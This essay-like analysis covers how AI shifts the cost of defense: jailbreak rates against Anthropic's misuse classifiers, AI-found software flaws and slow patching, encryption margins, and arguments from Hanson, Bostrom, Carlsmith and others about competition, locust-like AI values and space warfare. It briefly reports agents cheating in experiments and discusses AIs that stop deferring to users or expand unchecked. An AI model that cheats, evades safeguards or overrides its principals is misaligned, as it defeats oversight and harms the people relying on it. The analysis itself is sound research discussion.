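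A proof also changes the timing of the owner's defensive work. If the proof takes 20 person-years and the program then stays the same for 20 years, the work averages one person-year annually. If the program changes every month, someone has to keep repairing the proof. Proofs should save the most work for stable components that many systems share.

The cost of developing a fix can also be shared. A fix that costs $1 million to develop costs $1 per system when a million identical systems use it. Animals cannot share fixes this way, because each one has to mount its own immune response.

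Misuse filters are the defense with the clearest measurements. They check conversations with an AI model and block dangerous help, such as help making weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested these filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The share of attempts that got past the model's safeguards fell from 86% to 4.4%. The filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. The filters in a 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and Anthropic put their computing overhead at about 1%.

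These figures give a rough value for effectiveness. An overhead of 23.7% is 19% of the enlarged computing budget. The fraction getting through fell to about a twentieth, so

k = ln(86 / 4.4) / 0.19 ≈ 15

If the newer filters stop at least the same fraction for 1% of the budget, k is about 300. That is a twentyfold improvement in a year, but the two generations of filters faced different tests, and the results cover only one kind of attack. The filters mainly protect other people from the model's users, so most of the benefit does not appear in the budget of the company that pays for them.

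### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

The same abilities that help with proofs also help find flaws. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 after testing the browser with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organizations in 2026. That was more than ten times the number found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. Microsoft expected its security updates to keep growing for some time.

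Repair has lagged far behind discovery elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the figures for open-source projects up to May 22, 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model found | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 |
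| Fixes added to the software | 97 |

Only about 6% of the reports had led to a fix. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the lack of patches weird and criticized Anthropic for not releasing more details. Some of the reports may have been recent, so the final percentage should be higher. Anthropic attributes the gap between discovery and review to a shortage of reviewers.

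In the model of a program with 20 flaws, finding more flaws helps defenders little unless they also repair them faster. Suppose attackers find each flaw with a probability of 50% and defenders with a probability of 95%. If the defenders repair everything they find, the attackers have a 40% chance of getting in. If the defenders repair only 6% of what they find, the attackers are almost certain to get in.

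Rushing repairs adds to the cost of defense. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would act before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass attacks. Website owners had therefore borne a large response cost while direct losses were apparently still small, though the fixes may be why they stayed small.

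Identical copies make such emergencies worse. If ten different systems each have an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all ten fail that year is one in a hundred billion billion. If they are copies with the same flaw, that chance can be as high as 1%. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a civilization may not survive a year in which everything fails. A flaw in widely copied software is also worth more to an attacker, who can use it many times. Keeping several different designs reduces this danger, but each one must be developed and repaired separately.

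Anthropic expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can fix flaws before releasing new code, but it warns that attackers may have the advantage at first. Anthropic sells AI models, so its optimism deserves some caution. Its reasoning is sound for new code, but much old software will stay in use.

### Encryption as the best case

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to go through them all. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so if attackers become a million times faster, the owner can restore the old margin with 20 more bits.

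A longer encryption key gives the owner hardly any more work. In AES, the most widely used cipher, a 256-bit key takes 14 rounds of scrambling instead of the 10 for a 128-bit key, or 40% more, but it makes the attacker's search 2¹²⁸ times longer. When Google began encrypting all Gmail connections in 2010, encryption took less than 1% of the processor load on its front-end machines, according to the Google engineer Adam Langley. This is a measured defense share, but it covers only one defense and one budget.

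With encryption, the amount of defense needed grows with the logarithm of the attacker's power. If the owner's budget and the attacker's speed both keep doubling, the share of the budget spent on encryption shrinks toward zero, which is better for the owner than a share that only stays below a ceiling. This depends on attackers having no method much better than trying every key.

In public-key encryption, attackers do have better methods. RSA, for example, is secure only as long as nobody can find the two prime numbers whose product is a much larger number. The public record for RSA challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, published by PostQuantum.com, reports that in September 2026 Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896, both with the help of AI agents. Weis warned that many organizations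 with large computing fleets could now break 1024-bit keys.

The records do not threaten the 2048-bit keys that are now the usual minimum. By the standard formula for factoring difficulty, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much. Doubling the key length means the owner's computer does roughly eight times as much work each time it uses the private key, but each use still usually takes only about a millisecond. Finding and replacing old keys in equipment that nobody has updated for years takes more effort. A powerful quantum computer would break RSA at any practical key length, so many organizations are already moving to new methods.

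The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 raised a more basic worry. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle in which one has to set true-or-false variables so that a list of conditions holds. It stated that the worst-case time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI found a method whose worst-case time grows more slowly. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis or its stronger version, and have now lost that support.

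Finding a cipher's key can be written as a 3-SAT puzzle, but the refutation does not by itself make the search practical, because the puzzle has many more variables than the key has bits. Suppose a 128-bit key leads to a puzzle with 30,000 variables. Even a method that took only 2^√n steps for n variables would need about 2¹⁷³ steps, far more than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys. Factoring takes less than exponential time, yet RSA has remained useful for decades because its users could choose longer keys.

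Still, the refutation weakens a general argument for trusting encryption, that experts have long tried and failed to solve these problems. Nobody has proved that the usual ciphers are secure. Whether P equals NP, meaning that every puzzle with easily checked solutions can also be solved efficiently, is still an open question. If it does, and the method is practical, nearly all of these ciphers would fail. The one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and never reused, would remain secure, because Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a message encrypted this way reveals nothing about its content to someone without the key. But the two sides must first exchange that much key in secret, which is too inconvenient for most purposes.

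Cryptographers tend to worry more about what surrounds the mathematics than about the mathematics itself. In his lecture for the 2002 Turing Award, Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, observed that attackers usually bypass cryptography instead of breaking it. A recent example is libcrux, a formally verified library that includes replacements for RSA. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of libcrux's developers, reports that a bug in one of the library's internal components made it produce wrong outputs.

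Shamir also proposed that halving a system's vulnerability requires doubling the spending on security. In the worked model, each halving takes the same additional amount, which for encryption is one more key bit. Under Shamir's rule, each halving takes as much new spending as all the spending before it. If the rule holds for whole systems, even a perfect cipher makes only one part of a system's defense cheap.

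### Three situations in the worked model

The table below applies the worked model to three possible futures for an AI ecosystem. The ranges cover exposures from 0.5 to 1.

| Situation | Assumed effectiveness (k) | Best defense share | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly proven software | 100 | 4–5% | 5–6% |
| A continuing patch race | 20 | 11–14% | 16–19% |
| Attackers well ahead | 2 | 15–40% | 46–67% |

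In the first situation, proofs cover the software that matters most, and people or AI systems mainly maintain specifications and guard against fraud. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI could make this possible by automating the proofs, though Galois sells verification. In the second, both sides keep finding flaws, and defenders repair most of them in time. In the third, attackers find and use flaws so quickly that extra spending prevents little. Defenders would have to gain five times as much as attackers to move from the second situation to the first, while a tenfold relative gain by attackers would lead to the third.

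The evidence from 2026 fits the patch race best. Defenders are finding many flaws but fixing them slowly, and proofs cover only a small part of the world's software. But the effectiveness of 20, the other two effectiveness values and both exposures are guesses. The measured inputs are much narrower: the computing overhead of filters and encryption, the number of flaws found and fixed by a certain date, and the rate at which agents cheated in Vaid's experiments. Of the cases here, only the filters yield an estimate of effectiveness, and their values of 15 and 300 lie on either side of most of the table.

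Researchers also cannot tell from current security spending which row applies. Suppose a firm that spends 0.7% of its revenue on computer security has chosen the best amount. With an exposure of 0.5, its effectiveness would be about 870. With an exposure of 0.05, it could be about 23 or about 440. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure how much firms at several levels of security spending lose to attackers who use current AI.

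## Judging whether savings on defense become a surplus

Suppose AI halves the share of resources a civilization spends on defense, from 10% to 5%. The civilization could spend the 5% it saves on art or leisure, but its rivals save 5% too and may put it into growth. According to the displacement argument, civilizations that spend their savings on anything except growth then lose ground, just as animals that leave spare energy unused lose out to those that use it to produce offspring.

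### The displacement argument

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) worked this out for settlers who spread from star to star in small ships, or "seeds". Each seed that lands at an empty star system starts a colony, which grows and launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so whoever reaches one first gets it.

Suppose each colony launches 1,000 seeds and 100 of them start new colonies. Some settlers at the frontier could launch earlier with fewer seeds, or send them further and lose more on the way. They would still replace themselves, and they would reach the next empty systems first. Settlers can keep making this trade as long as each colony leaves more than one successor. Competition therefore turns surplus into speed until no surplus is left, and Hanson concludes that at a stable frontier only one of a colony's seeds survives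 on average.

Most of the settled volume eventually lies behind the frontier. Hanson assumes that the colonists there keep their ancestors' preferences, so they rush to catch up instead of building lasting civilizations. When Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked on a mailing list in 1998 whether the pressure would apply only at the borders between regions, Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said it would take a model to tell. The published model also omits differences in the resources needed to defend a colony, and it barely covers slower waves of settlers with other preferences, who might live on what the first wave left behind.

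The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, applied the argument to uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. People today have resources to spare partly because they have fewer children than they could support. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their population might double in days. A welfare program that guaranteed every copy an income would soon go bankrupt. Uploads that gave up their hobbies for work would outcompete the rest, and so might uploads that handed over one mental function after another to specialized software, until nobody conscious was left. Bostrom presents these scenarios as possibilities, not predictions.

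Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave the argument its most general form in 2014. He imagined rats on an island with plenty of food, where they have time to make art. Once there are as many rats as the island can feed, a group that gives up art to look for food loses fewer members, and after some generations no rat makes art. Four things have so far protected human societies from this: spare resources, physical limits such as the length of a pregnancy, markets and elections that reward serving people's wishes, and coordination. Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three and doubts that coordination will be strong enough to make up for them.

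Alexander also argues that a society that tries to shut out this competition will have to spend more and more of its resources on defense. If he is right, the share spent on defense may not stay low. Rivals outgrow a society that spends its savings on art, and their attacks may become harder to stop.

### How fast a lineage loses ground

The speed of displacement matters as much as its direction. Suppose two lineages start with equal output and each spends 5% of it on defense. One puts the remaining 95% into growth. The other, the spender, uses 5% for other ends and puts 90% into growth. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, then after the faster lineage has doubled n times,

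spender's output / faster lineage's output = 2^(−n × c / r)

where c is the share that goes to other ends and r is the share that the faster lineage reinvests. With 5% and 95%, the ratio halves every 19 doublings. Real lineages also have running costs. If these take 55% of output, the faster lineage reinvests only 40%, and the ratio halves every eight doublings.

| Doublings of the faster lineage | Its total growth | Spender's share of the total, no running costs | Spender's share, running costs of 55% |
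|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | A thousandfold | 41% | 30% |
| 20 | A millionfold | 33% | 15% |
| 40 | A trillionfold | 19% | 3% |
| 80 | A trillion trillionfold | 5% | 0.1% |

After 40 doublings without running costs, the spender's output has grown to more than 250 billion times its starting level. Bostrom distinguishes between losing everything and holding a shrinking fraction of the total. He considers the second a disaster too, because the faster lineage takes resources that could have served better purposes. It is still much milder than the first, since the spender goes on enjoying its surplus.

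The number of possible doublings is also limited. People use about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. Growing from current human use to the Sun's full output takes 44 doublings, or about 1,000 years at 3% a year. By then the spender would have 17% of the total without running costs, or 2% with them.

Growth beyond the solar system cannot stay exponential. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) notes that every settler takes up space, and Bostrom similarly points out that even expansion at the speed of light adds resources far more slowly than an unchecked population multiplies. Once growth slows, reinvestment helps a lineage win new territory mainly by making its ships faster or more likely to survive. Near the speed of light, extra energy adds little speed. With 5% more energy, a ship traveling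 at 90% of light speed would reach only 90.6%.

Once expansion ends, the outcome depends on whether territory can change hands. If it can't, the spender keeps its 17% indefinitely. Neither lineage has anything left to invest in, so both can use up to 95% of their output for other purposes. For the spender, that would be about three trillion times the energy people use today.

On Alexander's island, by contrast, the population has stopped growing but the rats still compete for every vacant place. If the two lineages filled vacancies in proportion to what they reinvest, the spender's share would keep shrinking, from 17% to 1% in about 55 generations. So the end of growth creates a lasting surplus only if holdings are also secure.

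War could speed up the spender's decline or reverse it. When the spender holds 17% of the resources, its rival has five times as much. In Hirshleifer's model, where sides fight over the resources they live on, the rival's lead grows to 25 to 1 after one round if the decisiveness m is 2, but shrinks to about 2.2 to 1 if m is 0.5. Bostrom accepts that strictly enforced property rights could protect what a lineage already owns, but the faster lineage would still reach unclaimed territory first.

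### Waiting until the expansion is over

The spender could avoid the loss by postponing its other goals. If it reinvested as much as its rival until the solar system was full, it would hold 50% instead of 17%, and could then start spending. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, made this argument in reply to Hanson in 2012. He compared a civilization that wants only to expand with one that wants to fill the universe with happy lives. Both would send out self-copying probes as fast as possible, but the second would add an instruction to start creating good lives once there was nothing left to settle.

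Such an instruction would add almost no weight to a probe that already has to carry engines, factories and a vast store of technical knowledge. Shulman guessed that the extra data would slow the probe by perhaps one part in a trillion. After ten billion light-years, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four days at nearly the speed of light.

A simple calculation shows how small the penalty has to be. If the faster civilization starts some distance behind the slower one, it catches up after roughly

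distance traveled = starting distance / speed penalty

If the two civilizations start 10 light-years apart, a speed penalty of 1% lets the faster one overtake the slower after about 1,000 light-years and take everything beyond. With a penalty of one in a trillion, it would need ten trillion light-years to overtake. The expansion of the universe puts everything beyond the nearest few billion light-years or so out of reach, so Shulman's civilization would keep nearly all of its share. The same holds for any penalty below about one in a billion, and even for a 1% penalty if the civilizations start 100 million light-years apart.

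Hanson agreed that patient settlers could end up with a large part of the universe, but pointed out that they would need a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program patience into a probe than to find it in a person. The number of generations also matters. *Space races* observes that Hanson's settlers make short trips, so selection acts over many generations, while long-range settlement needs only a few. With fewer generations, a lineage that has dropped the instruction has fewer chances to appear and get ahead.

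A reader also objected that settlers who cannot defend their systems efficiently may have to use everything they have for attack and defense. Shulman replied that interstellar distances are large, but accepted that the need for defense could rule out very slow plans, such as saving energy for trillions of years until the universe is colder and computers can do more with it. A civilization that could not guard its energy for that long could still use it quickly. So needing a high share of resources for defense would shorten the time the surplus lasts, but would not necessarily eliminate it.

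Waiting also means that the people who make the savings don't enjoy them. In the example, the first 1,000 years of growth would bring no surplus. Shulman's reply is convincing to someone who cares about the total over billions of years, but much less so to someone who hopes that savings on defense will improve life in this century.

### Values that pay for themselves

In a December 2025 keynote, Beren Millidge questioned whether competition removes human values in the first place. Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the others. Millidge gave several reasons. Improving any one ability brings diminishing returns, an organism that uses energy for one function has less for another, and every successful species creates openings for others. As one type becomes common, its competitors also gain more by specializing against it.

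Millidge argued that human values also came out of such competition. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, so evolution favored affection and loyalty, along with the anger that makes people punish cheats. Play and curiosity help animals learn. Societies later turned these drives into ideas such as justice and charity. Many competing AIs might develop similar values.

If this is right, some of the spender's spending on other ends may be an investment. In the example without running costs, the spender keeps up with its rival if friendship, play and art raise its output by about 5.6%, because 90% of the larger output equals 95% of the original. Competition would then remove only the values that use more resources than they bring in.

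Bostrom had considered a related hope, that art and play might survive as signals of fitness, like a peacock's tail. He gave three reasons for doubt. Minds that copy themselves do not need to attract mates. Auditors could check a mind's qualities less wastefully than a display would. And many displays have no value in themselves. In potlatch ceremonies, for example, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

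Several online commenters on Millidge's talk made a stronger objection, that AIs could cooperate without including humans, or any conscious being. One compared them to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, although a world of only corporations would be dead. Another pointed to how humans, who cooperate well with one another, have treated other animals. Someone defending the talk in a reply accepted that the cooperation might leave humans out, and that competition does not always produce good things.

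Another objection was that some people cooperate because they care about their friends, while others do so because they have calculated that it benefits them, and will betray an ally as soon as the calculation changes. An AI that is good at planning could be like the second group, working out when to cooperate, explore or punish without having any feelings about it. Millidge had also raised this possibility, and listed conditions under which cooperative values evolve, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings and too little computing power to calculate every move. AIs might not meet these conditions.

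The critics seem right about the main point. The plankton show that competition can preserve variety, but each kind still uses whatever resources it gets for survival and reproduction, so the variety isn't evidence of a surplus. Human history is better evidence that competition can produce beings with values worth having, but it is a single case, and humans could not copy themselves or merge.

### What relaxed competition has produced

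Millidge also doubted that slack, or freedom from competitive pressure, does much good. Most ways of moving away from an optimum make an organism worse, so slack mainly produces random drift, often toward strange things that nobody values. *Studies On Slack* (Alexander, 2020) argues that some slack is necessary for progress.

Alexander imagines eyeless animals on another planet. An eye has three parts, which have to evolve one after another. Each part requires a little extra food, and none is useful without the others. Suppose each part reduces the number of offspring by 1%. The descendants of an animal with one part then dwindle by 1% per generation, and there are about 100 animals in the line, on average, before it dies out. Each has a small chance of gaining the second part. If weaker competition halves the disadvantage, the line includes about 200 animals, which doubles the chance that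 one of them gains the second part. The chance of then gaining the third part also doubles, so a complete eye becomes about four times as likely. With no competition, though, animals with eyes would have no advantage, and eyes would not spread.

Most of the real cases come from business. After the Second World War, Japan protected its carmakers with high tariffs. This gave Toyota time to develop more efficient production methods, and it later sold its cars successfully in the United States. AT&T had a telephone monopoly when its Bell Labs invented the transistor, and Xerox dominated photocopying when its researchers developed laser printing and Ethernet. Alexander adds that universities give professors tenure, which lets them work on projects that take years to produce results.

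Readers disputed several of these cases. One argued that the hard part of evolving an eye is finding the right direction among an enormous number of wrong ones, and that slack does not help with this. Real eyes probably evolved because each stage was already useful. Bell Labs also gave its researchers a direction. According to an account another reader quoted, researchers whose work did not interest the company eventually had to change topics or leave.

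A long list of inventions also does not show that a monopoly is more inventive than a competitive industry. One firm that produces ten inventions a year looks more impressive than any of ten firms that produce two each, but the ten firms together produce twice as many. Universities existed for centuries before tenure became common, and one reader attributed its spread to teachers who organized for it in the 19th century. The Japanese case is stronger, but Alexander does not compare it with protected industries that failed, and Toyota still had to compete with Nissan at home.

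Even if all the cases were sound, they would show only that slack can be a good investment. Toyota's protected years mattered because its cars later sold abroad. Alexander compares slack to the money investors give an inventor who needs ten years to build a fusion reactor, which they expect to get back with a profit. A lineage that spends 5% of its output on such projects may overtake one that reinvests everything in what already works. The cases do not show whether a lineage can keep spending 5% on things that never yield a return.

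In Alexander's account, individuals usually can't choose slack on their own, because less relaxed rivals would outcompete them. A company, university or state can grant its members slack, but that slack lasts only as long as it helps the group compete with others. Only a group without serious rivals could keep slack that doesn't help it compete. Hanson (2008) argues that whether our descendants ever live in such a group depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period.

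Such a group can avoid the drift Millidge describes, because its members can decide what to do with their surplus, but only if they keep wanting the same things. Bostrom expects that error-correcting codes could prevent nearly all copying mistakes in digital minds, but not the changes that come from learning and growing up. If 1 in 1,000 of the members still spending their surplus switched to pure growth in each generation, and none switched back, half would have switched after about 700 generations, even if growth brought them no advantage.

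## Judging whether a surplus can be protected

A civilization with a surplus could try to protect it through agreements with its rivals, through an authority that keeps dangerous rivals from arising, or by settling where attackers can hardly reach it. Whatever it gives up for this protection counts as defense spending, even if none of it goes to weapons.

### Wasteful contests and locust-like values

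In a July 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems that people often treat as one. The first is contests that leave every party worse off. In an arms race, both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and use the savings elsewhere. Settlers who burn resources to reach the next star first are in the same position. Everyone has a reason to end this waste, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that agreements can end much of it, especially if better technology makes promises more reliable.

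An agreement to prevent waste does not help against a rival that wants the waste. Carlsmith calls an agent locust-like if it values growth and consumption for their own sake. Suppose settlers could burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else, even making paperclips, would agree to ban this. A locust-like agent would refuse because it wants to burn galaxies.

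Only an agent that values burning resources or fighting for its own sake has nothing to gain from a deal, and many agents that want to grow are probably less extreme. An agent that wants to control as much as possible for billions of years loses by burning what it controls, and it might accept a division of territory if war would leave it with less.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Agents with better values might keep their share of influence by copying their rivals' strategies. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) supposes that for any strategy an AI with its own goals could use to influence the long-run future, people with similar resources have an equivalent one that gains them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can later use for whatever they want. The name comes from a game theory argument about games such as Hex, where an extra piece never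 hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Shulman's patient settlers apply the same idea by expanding at full speed and enjoying the results later.

Christiano expected people who care less about the distant future to suffer only a one-time loss. Suppose two groups have equal resources, and one uses up half its resources and then reinvests as fast as the other. Its share of the total falls from 50% to 33% and stays there. If a group instead keeps spending 5% of its output, its share shrinks with every doubling. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could remove much of the future's value.

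Dai also argued that an AI that defers to people could fall behind one that doesn't, because people make mistakes and may not understand a subtle strategy. Christiano answered that users can give broad instructions, such as to make money and keep the users in control of that money. But users often can't tell whether they are in control, so the AI would have to act on what they would want after careful reflection. That requires an AI that understands people well and that they can trust.

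Carlsmith lists other ways the assumption could fail. Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. The most competitive strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, so good agents who copied it would give up what they were trying to protect. People may need to protect their fragile bodies and use resources to keep their descendants' values from drifting, while a rival does neither. Some values may spread more easily by persuasion, and reckless agents may act sooner. Carlsmith concedes that it is a little unfair to pick the most dangerous rival from all possible value systems, since real rivals may have scruples and weaknesses too.

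Physics limits at least one of the advantages, speed. Nothing travels faster than light, so no ship can be more than about 1% faster than one traveling at 99% of light speed. That difference is too small to matter between civilizations that start far enough apart.

### Agreements to spend less

Arms limits can save a lot because winning depends on relative strength. In Tullock's contest with a decisiveness of 1, each side spends 25% of the prize, V, for an even chance of winning it. If both spent 5%, their chances would still be even and each would save 20% of V.

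The difficulty is cheating. If one side keeps to 5%, the other does best to spend about 17%, which wins the prize 78% of the time. The honest side then does worse than it would have done with no agreement, so it has to discover the cheating early enough to rearm. Suppose that discovery sends both sides back to spending 25%. Cheating then pays only if the chance of discovery is below the figure in the last column:

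| Agreed spending by each side | Saving for each side | Chance that an undiscovered cheat wins | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of V | 10% of V | 61% | 20% |
| 10% of V | 15% of V | 68% | 31% |
| 5% of V | 20% of V | 78% | 43% |
| 1% of V | 24% of V | 90% | 57% |

Deeper cuts save more but require better inspection, because a small hidden force matters more when the other side has almost nothing. Inspection is worthwhile as long as it uses less than the agreement saves.

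Inspecting large weapons takes few resources. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends roughly €150 million a year checking that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. That is less than 0.01% of world military spending, though the agency's checks cover only one kind of weapon.

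New START failed for other reasons. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A civilization that has disarmed under an agreement therefore also needs a way to rearm if the agreement ends, and maintaining that ability uses resources continuously.

Software is harder to inspect than missiles because a cyberweapon or an AI model fits on a disk. Inspectors could count large computing centers, which use a lot of electricity, but to learn what the computers are doing, they might have to see secrets that the owner needs for its own defense. Distance also delays enforcement. If an inspector ten light-years away discovers cheating, the report takes ten years to arrive, and any response takes at least another ten. Inspectors would need the power to act on the spot, and an agreement that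 gave them this power would start to resemble a government.

### Preventing dangerous rivals from arising

Carlsmith proposes stopping locust-like agents from arising or from growing strong enough to matter, since they will not agree to limits. This could mean banning their creation, or limiting space settlement, reproduction, technical progress and military power. Enforcement takes resources indefinitely, because the authority has to keep watching even if no such agent ever appears. The growth that everyone gives up under the limits also counts as defense spending.

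Carlsmith is uneasy about this answer and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. An authority strong enough to stop every dangerous rival could become totalitarian. It could also cause stagnation, as guilds and monopolies do when they keep newcomers out, and end the learning and experimentation that make a future worth having. People who favor central control tend to picture the version they prefer, but they may get a much worse one.

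It may also be impossible, because the authority would have to foresee new threats and prevent conflict among its own members, some of whom might come to value power for its own sake and gain influence as a result. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least when locust-like values are involved.

An audience member suggested banning only locust-like value systems. This would be less oppressive and need less enforcement than a broader ban. But it requires a line between locust-like values and the rest, and another listener pointed out that the first such agents will probably be only partly locust-like.

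A complete system of control would be extremely demanding. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) lists what a government would need to prevent disasters that could destroy a galaxy-wide civilization, and remarks that much of the list amounts to a description of God. The government would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers and be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would have to know every route to such a disaster, observe anyone who might be taking one, and be able to stop them. It would also have to bring any alien civilizations into the system or work with them.

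Stone later considered a more modest arrangement, in which nobody except an enforcer may own more than a fixed amount. Suppose the limit is 0.1% of all resources and the enforcer holds 1%. The enforcer has at least ten times as much as any one member, but eleven members at the limit have more combined. To have more than a hundred such members, it would need over 10%. The enforcer can use its resources for good purposes in quiet times, so they are not all lost, but the members have to trust it not to become corrupt or change its goals.

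### Holding territory in space

A setting is defense-dominant if holding a resource takes much less effort than seizing it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in a reply to Carlsmith that space is probably like this. Places are far apart and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources, so whoever settles one first can hold it with a small fraction of its resources, unless an attacker uses far more. Greenblatt put the probability of defense dominance at about 80%. If that estimate is right, doing nothing about locust-like agents would lose about 20% of the future's value on average.

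A simple formula shows what this means for the defense share:

defense share = a × A

Here A is the attacker's spending as a multiple of the defender's budget, and a is the defense spending needed to stop one unit of attack. If a is 1% and A is 5, the defender must spend 5% of its budget on defense. If A is 100, it must spend the whole budget. So even strong defense dominance limits the share of the budget spent on defense only if attackers can't keep growing relative to the defender.

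The loss of 20% assumes that locust-like agents take everything if space is not defense-dominant and nothing if it is. But defense dominance protects only territory that someone already holds. If fast expanders still captured 10% of the value by reaching empty space first, the average loss would be

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%

The loss would be smaller if a world of locust-like agents had some value of its own. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether, for example, any mind intelligent enough to reflect on itself is conscious.

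Greenblatt's estimate also helps to judge central control. Suppose control would prevent the whole 20% loss but take 5% of all resources, and that it has a probability p of ending in a tyranny that makes the future worthless. It is then better than doing nothing only if

0.95 × (1 − p) > 0.8

which means that p must be below about 16%. For an authority that is supposed to last for billions of years, that seems hard to guarantee.

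### A war between galaxies

The most detailed argument for defense dominance is Millidge's *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). Millidge imagines a war between civilizations in the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years apart, each able to use the energy of its entire galaxy. Millidge concludes that an attacker would need far more mass and energy than a prepared defender, and would probably use up more than it could gain by settling what was left.

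A laser beam arrives without warning, but the attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. If a habitat changed its speed by one meter per second at the start of those 5 million years, it would end up about 160 billion kilometers from its expected position, more than a thousand times the distance from Earth to the Sun. The attacker could use a wider beam to cover more space, but the career advice organization 80,000 Hours points out in a video about the essay that the beam would quickly become too weak to do serious damage.

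Solid projectiles can steer toward a moving target, but they travel more slowly than light. If a projectile traveled at 90% of light speed, a defender that saw the launch would have about 280,000 years of warning and would only have to push the projectile off course.

Invasion ships also have to slow down. Millidge, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), explains that they must carry their braking fuel the whole way, and that their exhaust would point at the defenders for thousands of years. If the exhaust leaves the engine at a tenth of light speed, a ship braking from half of light speed needs about 240 tons of ship and fuel for each ton that arrives. A ship braking from 90% of light speed needs about 2.5 million tons. Peaceful settlers also have to carry braking fuel, but they don't come under attack while they brake.

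An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, accepts the conclusion but finds fault with several of the steps. Its main objection is that laser beams spread. At a distance L, a beam of wavelength λ from an emitter of width D covers a circle of radius

r = 1.22 × λ × L / D

A near-infrared beam from an emitter 1,000 km wide would have a radius of about 29 million km at Andromeda, while Millidge expects such lasers to hit targets a few hundred kilometers across. The critique calls the emitter too small by ten orders of magnitude, but its own formula gives a factor of only about 100,000 at this wavelength. The emitter would have to be about 100 million km wide, which a civilization with structures all around its star might manage, so lasers would still threaten anything that can't move.

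According to another calculation in the critique, deflecting a million-ton projectile would take about 10²⁰ joules, far more than a nudge. But accelerating it to 90% of light speed takes about 10²⁶ joules, so the defender would still need only about a millionth of the attacker's energy.

Its most serious objection is that Millidge assumes two equal civilizations. An attacker that has already consumed several galaxies would have a much larger A in the formula above. Millidge also makes exceptions for young civilizations, which may be easy to destroy in a first strike, and for attackers who hate the defender enough to fight at a loss. Agents that love fighting would fall under the second exception.

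### Where distance protects less

Protection shrinks quickly as distances get shorter. Between stars 10 light-years apart, the attacker's information is only 20 years old when a beam arrives. The habitat that changed its speed by one meter per second would be about 630,000 km from its expected position, less than twice the distance to the Moon. Millidge's argument about galaxies therefore supports Greenblatt's estimate less strongly when the rivals live around neighboring stars.

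Within the solar system, attackers may have the advantage. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes the political scientist Daniel Deudney's warning that giant lasers might strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth. Goodman's *Offensive Dominance in Space* argues that advances in weapons, tracking and the ability to move things in orbit already favor attackers near Earth, and recommends that the US Space Force prioritize defensive technology and share more information. A civilization would have to survive this vulnerable stage before distance could protect it.

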